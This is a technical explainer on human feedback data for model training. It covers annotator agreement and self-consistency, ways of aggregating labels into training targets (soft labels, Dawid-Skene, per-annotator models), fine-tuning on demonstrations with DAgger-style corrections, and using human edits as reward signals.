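The counts help explain the low score. Both annotators accepted 70 replies, both rejected 10, and they split on the other 20. When one of them rejected a reply, the other rejected it only half the time. That is a problem for a team that mainly wants to catch bad replies, even though the annotators agreed 80% of the time overall.

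Kappa behaves oddly when one answer dominates. If two annotators each accept 95 of 100 replies and reject entirely different ones, they agree on 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants should use what they remember about a person's preferences, both annotators marked all 400 preferences as still valid. They agreed 100% of the time, but kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. It is safer to report the counts as well. With more than two annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles missing answers and ordered scales.

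### Agreement on the wrong thing

If the shop hired only people like the seven who skipped the policy page, they would agree on reply B every time. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they share a misunderstanding or read an ambiguous instruction the same way. Agreement is evidence that a measure is reliable, which a good measure must be, but a reliable measure can still capture the wrong thing. Common ways of raising agreement, such as selecting annotators who match the researchers or discarding outlying votes, can also make a shared mistake harder to see.

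To test validity, the shop needs to compare the votes with something other than more votes of the same kind. It could have the staff who handle refunds label a sample, though Harvey and colleagues warn that expert labels are also only a stand-in for the truth. It could also show annotators two copies of reply B that differ only in the refund period. If they don't reliably choose the copy that says 30 days, their votes aren't measuring accuracy.

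Low agreement among annotators isn't always a fault. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. These can look alike in the data but need different remedies. Clearer guidelines help if annotators disagree about what "better" means, but not if the policy page was down and nobody could check it. For a descriptive question about taste, there may be nothing to fix.

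### Whether annotators agree with themselves

When researchers measure agreement between people, they assume that each person would give the same answer again, but they rarely check. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their own labels. The study then had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. They matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and other people's 66.7% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently. The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on easier items. The researchers had also hoped that self-agreement would distinguish ambiguous items from subjective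 ones, but their experiment didn't support this.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar figure for preferences between model replies. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. If every pair were equally difficult and the two votes were independent, each person would have chosen their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under the same assumptions, two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. When the original preference was slight, the repeat matched in just 17 of 29 cases, and the researchers dropped slight preferences from their tests of models. This makes the data less noisy, but it also removes the close comparisons, where human judgements would help a model most.

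Ratings vary in how much they change when the same person repeats them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who scored the same neutral answer to a question about Kanye West 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers attributed only one of the inconsistencies they examined, about 2%, to genuine instability in what the person preferred, and the others to causes such as opinions formed on the spot. Most widely used preference datasets can't show how common such inconsistencies are, because they rarely include two ratings of the same reply by the same person.

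Even an expert may label the same material differently on different occasions. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's function, three times over periods of up to ten months. Agreement between the expert's own attempts, measured by kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. This is one reader on an unusual task, but the result suggests that people may be more consistent in where they divide a text than in how they label its parts.

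Annotators sometimes change how they score in the same way. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a set of texts a second time, and their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores did with their own first ones. Their agreement improved because both had changed how they scored. A project that runs for weeks may end with annotators applying a different standard from the one they started with. Developers can check for this by having people label the same texts before and after the main task, as *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) did.

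### Collecting in batches

According to Lambert, a developer buying preference data from an outside company first agrees with it on detailed instructions that spell out priorities and awkward cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book annotators weeks ahead. A small contract, worth around $500,000, might then run for six weeks with weekly deliveries.

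The developer spends the early weeks mostly on calibration, reading the data and correcting misunderstandings, and often throws out a larger share of these batches than of later ones. Discarding early votes makes sense if the guidelines have changed. People who voted before the shop told them to check the date used different criteria from those who voted afterwards, and mixing their votes gives the reward model a target that nobody intended. By the fourth or fifth week the developer hopes to see the model improving. A team without working training and evaluation tools can't tell whether it is, and may spend the final weeks buying comparisons of replies from a model it doesn't trust.

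Batches also let the developer collect on-policy data, meaning judgements of replies from the current model or a recent version of it. Models differ in their habits, and training changes those habits, so new comparisons cover faults that older ones may miss. If the shop's assistant learns to give the right refund period but starts apologising in every sentence, last month's comparisons will include many judgements about wrong refund periods and few about excessive apologies. Meta collected human preferences for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert says the need for on-policy data isn't well documented, although research has found it particularly important for effective preference training.

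Demonstrations don't have to be updated as the model changes, because developers train the pretrained model on them directly and the loss doesn't compare them with the model's own outputs.

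## Turning class labels into a target and a loss

Five annotators read a comment under a news article, and three call it toxic. Training requires a target to compare with the model's output. The developer could use "toxic" because most annotators chose it, 0.6 because that share chose it, or another value if some annotators are more reliable than others. Depending on the target, the next training step can raise or lower the model's toxicity score for the comment.

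### Where cross-entropy comes from

The refund example used cross-entropy without deriving it. It follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Let *p* be the model's probability that an annotator calls this comment toxic. If the annotators answer independently, the probability of their five answers is *p*³(1 − *p*)². Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing which *p* is best. Dividing by five and reversing the sign then gives a loss:

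$$L = -\bigl(0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)\bigr)$$

With more than two classes, the loss is $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, where $t_k$ is the target for class *k* and $p_k$ is the probability the model assigned to it. If only one answer was recorded, its target is 1 and every other target is 0, so the loss is minus the log of the probability the model assigned to that answer.

The model produces *p* indirectly. It computes a score *s*, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a target *t*, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the score:

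$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{dL}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{ds} = \frac{p-t}{p(1-p)}\cdot p(1-p) = p - t$$

The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the same result for each class's score when there are many classes.

Suppose the model gives the comment a probability *p* of 0.6. With the majority answer as the target, *t* is 1, the loss is 0.51 and the gradient is −0.4, so training raises *p*. It would keep raising *p* on every pass, because *p* never quite reaches 1. With a target of 0.6, the gradient is zero and training leaves *p* unchanged. The loss is then 0.67, which is higher than 0.51 even though the model already matches the target. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because cross-entropy has two parts. One is the entropy of the annotators' answers,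 which training can't change. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' and is zero when they match. Losses computed on different kinds of target therefore can't be compared directly.

### What the trained model estimates

For comments the model can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when *p* equals their average target. A model trained on individual answers therefore estimates how likely an annotator from this pool, following these instructions, is to say "toxic", rather than whether the comment is actually toxic.

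A model trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most of a panel will call a comment toxic, which differs from the share of the annotator pool that would call it toxic. If that share is 60%, a random panel of five will have a majority for "toxic" 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. Adding annotators to each panel therefore makes the model more confident, even though opinion in the pool is just as divided.

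The difference can determine whether a comment is removed. Suppose a website's moderators think that removing a comment a reader finds acceptable is twice as bad as leaving up one the reader finds toxic. They should then remove a comment only if the probability that a reader finds it toxic is above two thirds. The comment stays up under the model trained on individual answers, which gives 0.60, but is removed under the model trained on majorities of five, which gives 0.68.

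### Weighting annotators with Dawid-Skene

Majority vote counts every annotator equally. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979 for combining doctors' diagnoses, as *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) recounts. Their model assumes that each item has one true class, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true class. Given everyone's answers, the probability that the true class is *k* is

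$$P(k \mid \text{answers}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C_j(\text{answer}_j \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the prior, or how common class *k* is overall, and $C_j$ is annotator *j*'s confusion matrix.

Suppose the three who said "toxic" are right 60% of the time, the two dissenters are right 90% of the time, and the prior is even. If the comment is toxic, the probability of these five labels is 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00216. If it isn't, the probability is 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.05184. The probability of "toxic" is therefore 0.00216 / 0.054 = 0.04, even though most annotators chose it. With 0.04 as the target, the gradient at *p* = 0.6 is +0.56, so training lowers the score. One vote from an accurate annotator outweighs five from the others. With these five labels, "toxic" would be the more likely class only if toxic comments made up more than 96% of the data.

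Developers rarely know these accuracies and have to estimate them along with the answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, describes the usual procedure, which statisticians call expectation-maximisation:

1. Estimate the correct answer for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compute each annotator's error rates against those estimates.
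3. Re-estimate the answers, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, such as a fixed number of rounds.

The full method estimates each answer as a probability. Suppose an annotator labels three comments whose current probabilities of being toxic are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and marks the first and third as toxic. The annotator's estimated rate of recognising toxic comments is (0.9 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.63.

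The dissenters' accuracy of 0.9 must come from other comments, since they lost the vote on this one. Without known answers, "accurate" means only that a person's answers fit the pattern in everyone's answers. The same data would fit equally well if the two true classes were swapped and everyone were mostly wrong. To discourage that swapped solution, the version of the algorithm in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts every annotator's accuracy between 0.5 and 1. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used Dawid-Skene to combine two language models' labels, started from 400 human labels instead.

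*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the model also assumes annotators' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. If the two dissenters had misread the guidelines in the same way and always answered alike, the second vote would add nothing, and the probability of "toxic" would be 0.27 instead of 0.04. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model ignores difficulty, so it assigns the same probability to an annotator misjudging a plain insult as a sarcastic one. A full confusion matrix also needs a lot of data, because it has two free parameters per annotator for two classes and 90 for ten. Some later versions instead either estimate a single accuracy for each person or group similar annotators together.

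### Keeping the split as a soft label

A soft label uses the annotators' shares as the target, here 0.6 toxic and 0.4 not toxic. The developer can instead show the model one randomly chosen vote at a time, which gives the same expected objective. For example, when the model predicts 0.6 toxic, three votes in five give a gradient of −0.4 and two give +0.6, so the average is zero, as it is with the soft label.

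Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft labels with majority votes on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model. They used a subset of CIFAR-10H with more disputed photographs, as well as two text datasets: ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another, and a dataset with about seven judgements per item on politeness. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a whole language model on ChaosNLI. The table gives accuracy against the majority label and distance from the annotators' distribution, where lower is better. The distance is KL divergence except in the top row, which gives cross-entropy.

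| Study and data | Accuracy, majority target | Accuracy, soft target | Distance, majority target | Distance, soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, photographs | 85.7% | 86.9% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Singh and colleagues, disputed photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Singh and colleagues, ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Singh and colleagues, politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
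| Kohli, ChaosNLI | 76.9% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Soft labels brought the model closer to the annotators every time, as expected, because soft-label training minimises that distance. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32% in the distance, but their results show 32% only for the photographs, with 13% and 16% for the text. Accuracy clearly improved in just one row.

Kohli also measured the correlation between the model's uncertainty about an item and the annotators' disagreement over it, which neither kind of training optimises directly. The correlation was 0.49 with majority targets and 0.64 with soft ones. Label smoothing, which needs only the majority label and moves a fixed share of each target to the other classes, never got above 0.49. It makes the model less confident about everything, so the model can't learn which items are ambiguous.

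Some of the benefit credited to soft labels may come from the fresh annotation that produced them. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) measured the two effects separately on handwritten digits that people disagreed about. New majority labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.7 points, depending on the network, and making the labels soft added another 0.9 to 4.9 points.

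Five annotators give only a rough soft label. If they split 3–2, the winning label's share has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 0.22, so its share in the whole pool of annotators could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. Kohli found that about ten annotators per item captured 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence, but that learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 annotators. Most language datasets have three to five per item. With so few, showing the model one vote at a time may work better than training it on the shares. With five votes per photograph, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh got a cross-entropy of 0.56 using single votes and 0.59 using shares, though they ran each version only five times.

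Another way to get a soft label from fewer people is to ask each annotator for probabilities, as *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) did with images. But one person's doubt differs from disagreement between people. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five annotators whether one sentence followed from another and how confident they were. Their average confidence was still 4.67 out of 6 on the 39 items that split them 3–2, compared with 5.39 on unanimous ones. One fairly confident person's probabilities could easily fail to reflect that others are just as confident of the opposite.

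Expected calibration error, the usual test of a model's confidence, works against soft labels because it compares the model's stated confidence with how often it matches the majority label. If people split 62/25/13 and the model reports exactly that, the 62% is scored as underconfident. Kohli's soft-label model does worse than the majority-trained one on this measure (0.098 against 0.036), but better when measured against the annotators' actual distribution (0.031 against 0.090). *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows with a constructed example that standard methods of correcting a model's confidence can improve the majority-based score while worsening the score based on the annotators' distribution.

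### Predicting each annotator separately

A soft label of 0.6 doesn't record which annotators called the comment toxic. An annotator-specific model keeps that information by passing the comment through shared layers and then through a separate output for each annotator. If all five outputs start at 0.6, the gradient is −0.4 for each of the three annotators who said "toxic" and +0.6 for each of the other two. These gradients average to zero, as the soft label's gradient would be at 0.6, but the individual outputs begin to separate. The developer can later average the predictions, take their majority or use only some annotators' predictions.

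Annotators who label few items are hard to model. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset used in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), one of eleven annotators labelled 7,982 items and another labelled 676. To address this, Belay and colleagues group annotators who tend to agree, usually into three clusters, and predict each cluster's answer. Across hate speech datasets in 13 languages, this scored an average of 73.9 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight, compared with 61.2 for training on the majority vote. Much of that gap comes from isiZulu, where the majority-trained model scored only 21.0. Without isiZulu, the gap shrinks from 12.7 points to 8.0. Belay and colleagues scored every model against majority labels, so these results show that separate outputs can help predict the majority but don't establish that they represent the minority well.

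In the 2025 competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), teams predicted both soft labels and individual annotators' answers on four datasets. The three best systems overall predicted individual answers first and built the soft labels from them. On a sentence-inference task where the same four people had labelled every item, the best system's error rate was 0.12, compared with 0.35 for always guessing the most frequent answer. That system also had access to the annotators' written explanations. On the irony task, which had 506 annotators, the lowest error rate was 0.29, compared with 0.32 for the simple guess, and no other team clearly beat that guess. Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether such systems can predict new annotators' answers.

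Knowing a newcomer's age or gender probably wouldn't help much. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that training a language model on a person's past labels improved predictions of their ratings by a fairly large margin, but adding gender, age, race and education made no significant difference. The competition's winning team found the same pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose every comment is either toxic or harmless, and annotators have a 20% chance of mislabelling any comment. Toxic comments get "toxic" labels 80% of the time, and harmless ones get them 20% of the time. A model that minimises cross-entropy learns to predict these rates as the probability of toxicity, 0.8 and 0.2. It is less confident than it should be, but it still puts every comment on the correct side of 0.5, and more data makes its estimates steadier.

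Suppose that annotators misread a dialect and call 70% of harmless comments in it toxic. The loss is lowest when the model gives those comments a 0.7 probability of being toxic, and more labels from the same people only make it learn that number more precisely. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a shared mistake from a correct label, so the fix has to come from outside the labels, such as giving annotators better context. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that telling annotators a writer's likely race or dialect changes their hate speech judgements.

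Random errors do more damage when a large model sees the same wrong label many times and memorises it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured a cross-entropy of 0.50 when they drew a new vote for each photograph on every pass through the data, and 0.67 when they kept the same vote for 50 passes.

Mean absolute error is a loss that resists random flips. It equals 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. With two classes, the losses for the two possible answers always add up to 1. If a fraction ρ of labels are flipped at random and ℓ is the loss on the correct label, the expected loss is

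$$(1-\rho)\,\ell + \rho\,(1-\ell) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,\ell$$

As long as ρ is below one half, this is lowest exactly where ℓ is lowest, so the flips don't change the best model. Cross-entropy lacks this property, which is why, above, its best answer moved from 1 to 0.8.

The drawback of mean absolute error is that the model learns slowly. If an example is correctly labeled "toxic" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the score is −0.99 under cross-entropy but only about −0.01 under mean absolute error. Surprising labels therefore have little effect on training, whether they are wrong or right. Mean absolute error also doesn't help with the dialect, because annotators flip more than half of the harmless labels there.

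Mean absolute error also treats the two dissenting votes on the original comment as noise. Its average over the five votes is 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*, or 0.6 − 0.2*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. A developer who chooses this loss assumes that the comment has one correct label and that the majority found it.

### Noise to remove, or information to keep

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that efforts to minimise disagreement between annotators assume a single ground truth, when a question may be subjective or have several plausible answers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues add that an annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense only if the average is the truth. Someone from the group that a comment targets may understand it better than the average annotator does. They also cite a finding that aggregated labels disproportionately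 match white annotators' answers. Disagreement also extends beyond matters of opinion. People labelling photographs, for example, differ over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

The strongest reason for treating disagreement as noise is that some of it is noise. *Consistency is Key* found that people sometimes change their answers when they label the same item again. A soft label of 0.6 could mean that 60% of people always say "toxic", or that everyone says it 60% of the time. A developer would need repeated answers from the same people to find out which. Some annotators also don't try, and a soft label would include their answers. In the two datasets that Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) examined in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, quality checks had identified 15% and 19% of annotators as spammers.

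Filtering out annotators who give unusual answers is a poor way to remove spammers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three common filters that judge people by their answers alone. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label moved away from the genuine annotators' average. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead of spammers, most of whom gave answers that looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than click at random. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues accept that methods for preserving disagreement will see limited use until there are better ways to control quality. One option they describe is to include items on which no reasonable person could disagree.

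It is also unclear what the remaining disagreement reflects. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed one full dataset on hate speech and another on offensiveness, and found no reliable effect of any annotator trait by itself. The wording of the comment mattered more, as did some combinations of wording and trait. For instance, hateful words influenced older annotators' offensiveness ratings more than younger annotators'. The procedure matters too. When Munir and colleagues held interviews before labelling, the harm ratings had an average entropy of 2.05 bits, compared with 1.88 for the same posts without interviews. Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target. But a different pool of annotators or a different screen would have produced a different distribution, so the developer still has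 to decide whose answers the model should learn and under what conditions to collect them.

The choice of target should depend on whether annotators could in principle check the answer. If a refund period is 30 days, that answer is correct even if most annotators miss it, so the developer should look for reliable annotators or known answers and use them to correct the other labels. Whether a comment is toxic often depends on the reader, and a soft label or separate outputs will describe that variation better than a majority vote. Many datasets contain both kinds of item, and developers often can't sort them in advance, but they can at least store each annotator's answers separately. They can then compute a majority label, a soft label or a Dawid-Skene probability at any time, whereas they couldn't recover the individual answers from a single final label.

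## Training on demonstrations, corrections and critiques

Training on demonstrations uses almost the same loss as training on class labels, even though the annotator writes a whole reply instead of picking one answer from a short list. At each position in the reply, every token in the model's vocabulary is a class, and the token the annotator wrote is the label.

### The loss on a written reply

For a prompt *x* and a written reply with tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$, the loss for supervised fine-tuning is

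$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where π is the model's probability for the next token and $y_{<j}$ is the reply up to that point. The sum has no terms for the prompt. The model reads the customer's question but incurs no loss for failing to predict it, which Lambert calls prompt masking. In a longer conversation, the developer can compute the loss on the assistant's final reply or on all its replies. Using all of them gets more out of the data, but it also trains the model to imitate any early reply that the customer went on to complain about.

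Fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate (the size of each step) than pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning datasets have grown quickly. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert puts Tülu 3's fine-tuning data at about 300 million tokens and the reasoning data for Olmo 3, about a year later, at about 20 billion.

The loss weights every token equally, so a demonstrator can't use it to show which parts of a reply matter most. Suppose the shop's example reply opens with "Thanks" and later gives the refund period as "30 days". If the model gives "Thanks" a probability of 0.1 and "30" a probability of 0.2, their losses are 2.30 and 1.61. Training then pushes harder on the greeting, although a customer would mind a wrong refund period more than a missing greeting.

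The loss also can't specify which outputs to avoid. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "30", which the writer used, and 0.3 each to "60" and "thirty". As with class labels, the gradient for each token's score is its predicted probability minus its target. That gives −0.8 for "30" and +0.3 for each of the others, so training lowers the scores of a harmful error and a harmless synonym by the same amount, because the writer used neither. A developer could give each token its own weight, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

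### Errors that build on each other

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake that no demonstrator would have made, it has to continue from that mistake, and the demonstrations don't show how to recover. The same thing happens to a robot that drifts off the path its teacher took. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

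Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad it can get. Let a task have *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let *J* be the expected total cost. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

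The square appears because the learner can make its first mistake at any of *T* steps, and one mistake can spoil every remaining step. In some problems, the growth is quadratic in *T*.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
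3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

The error rate now describes the states that matter. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the states that it visits itself, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and *u* = 2, the extra cost is at most 0.2, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. This comparison uses the same error rate for both bounds, but DAgger's may be higher because the learner has to imitate the expert in more varied states, including messy ones.

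The linear bound depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to answer in any state, and some policy available to the learner must fit all the collected answers well. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which a neural network's loss generally isn't. Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

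Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a human expert supplied the correct steering for each image. Adding more of the expert's own laps to the training data stopped helping, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, where a planning program played the expert, the learner trained on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations contained no examples of getting unstuck. The benefit was smaller for handwriting recognition, where an error only makes the next prediction start from a wrong letter. DAgger reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training.

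### Whether fixed demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for a learner trained with the log loss, the loss in the formula for written replies. The older analysis bounds the error rate per step and then assumes that each error can ruin the rest of the run. But the log loss adds up over a whole demonstration, so a policy that departs from the expert at any point assigns the whole demonstration a low probability. With *n* demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run is roughly log|Π|/*n*, however long the run is. A departure adds at most *T* to the cost of a run, so the total extra cost grows linearly with *T*. Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert about the learner's own states can't improve on this without further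 assumptions.

The linear-growth result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the learner uses one policy at every step, and that the candidate policies include the expert's own. People who write replies to customers don't fit the first condition well, since two good replies seldom share their wording. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when the expert's actions vary, unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. The third condition fails if a small model can't represent the policy of the person or much larger model it imitates. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse, and the results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut. They accept that learning from the expert's online answers often helps in practice, but think existing theory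 is too coarse to explain when.

Recent work on coding agents, which are language models that search and edit a codebase over many turns, favours training data from states the learner itself reaches. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a student model begins a task and a stronger model takes over at a random turn. In one run the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. The method keeps only runs whose final code passes its tests, and it masks the student's turns so that training imitates only the stronger model's recovery. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, this resolved more issues than training on complete expert runs, with relative gains of 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with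 32 billion. The larger model resolved 40.0% of issues, compared with 36.4% for an earlier model trained on a similar number of expert runs, although that model's own developers had reported 40.2%.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The student trains on the teacher's choice of action at every turn, including turns where the student acted. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters resolved 27.3% and 29.8% of issues, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the gains were only 1 and 3 points. Li and colleagues also tried letting the student start and the teacher finish, much as Lauffer and colleagues did. That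 beat ordinary fine-tuning but was only competitive with the best alternative.

A stronger model served as the expert in both studies. Lauffer and colleagues note that a coding task can take up to 80 turns, so a human expert following Li and colleagues' method might have to write 80 answers for one task. People more often wait until something goes wrong and then correct it.

### An edit as a demonstration

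Suppose the shop gives reply B to an editor, who changes "60 days" to "30 days" and nothing else. The developer can use the edit as a demonstration, a comparison or evidence about what the editor values.

When the corrected reply is used as a demonstration, the model is trained to imitate the whole text, almost all of which it wrote itself. If the reply has 120 tokens, and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other 119 tokens a probability of 0.9, the total loss is about 14.8. The correction accounts for only 2.3 of that, or 16%. The rest trains the model to be more confident in its own wording, even though the editor may have found the sympathy for the boots excessive but not worth changing.

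The developer can mask the unchanged tokens, leaving the loss

$$L = -\log \pi(\text{"30"} \mid x, \text{reply B up to the error})$$

This is a DAgger label. The state is the text the model wrote, and the label is what the person would have written next. It has the same limits as any demonstration, because training on it lowers the probability of "60" no more than that of an equally probable "thirty".

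Products that draft emails or replies collect corrections whenever users edit a draft before sending it. The final version is a demonstration the developer didn't have to pay for, but the user wasn't trying to teach the model. A user in a hurry may leave faults in. Another may add details the model couldn't have known, such as a colleague's nickname or a mention of last night's phone call, and fine-tuning on these edits trains the model to make up similar details. A developer can instead ask a language model to describe what a user's edits have in common, such as "prefers short closings", and add that description to later prompts. This doesn't change any parameters, and the user can read the description and object to it.

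### An edit as a comparison

The developer can also record that the corrected reply B′ beat the original B. The loss is the comparison loss, which the next section covers:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(B') - r(B)\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between the two replies' scores into a probability. Both replies thank the customer and sympathise about the boots, so warmth can't explain the preference for one over the other, whereas the ten annotators' votes between A and B favoured warmth over accuracy. The pair also gives the model a reply to avoid.

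The edit shows only that B′ is better than B, not that it is better than A. The human-edited version also wins in every such pair, so if editors tend to shorten replies, a reward model trained on many of these pairs can learn that shorter replies are better.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) gets further comparisons from when a person steps in. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. One set of pairs treats the corrected movement as better than what the robot was about to do, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. Another set compares moments before the correction, on the assumption that the person saw things getting steadily worse, so that each moment was better than the next. A variant assumes that the robot did well up to some peak and then got worse.

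Nobody can observe how much a person values a movement, so Wang tested the learned values on two tasks: inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and predicting how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The table gives the errors from the tests Wang used to choose the settings.

| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the correction (seconds) |
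|---|---|---|
| Corrected movement over planned one, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Corrected movement over planned one, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Each moment before the correction over the next | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Rise to a peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The way people corrected the robot was most informative about the goal, and what happened just before the correction was most informative about its timing. Combining the two worked well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections weren't in the training data, but wasn't significantly better than the best single source on either. The evidence has other limits. The model was trained to infer goals using the true goal, so it didn't learn from the comparisons alone. Every run in the data ended in a correction, so the timing test doesn't show whether the model can recognise behaviour that a person would leave alone. Wang also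 didn't train a robot on the learned values.

### An edit as evidence about what someone values

A developer may want to learn the reason for a correction, so that it carries over to new situations. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features φ, such as a robot arm's distance from each object, with unknown weights θ. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, credit Bajcsy and colleagues with treating a push on a robot as evidence about such weights and updating them while the robot works. The simplest rule of this kind is

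$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(\phi(\text{corrected path}) - \phi(\text{original path})\bigr)$$

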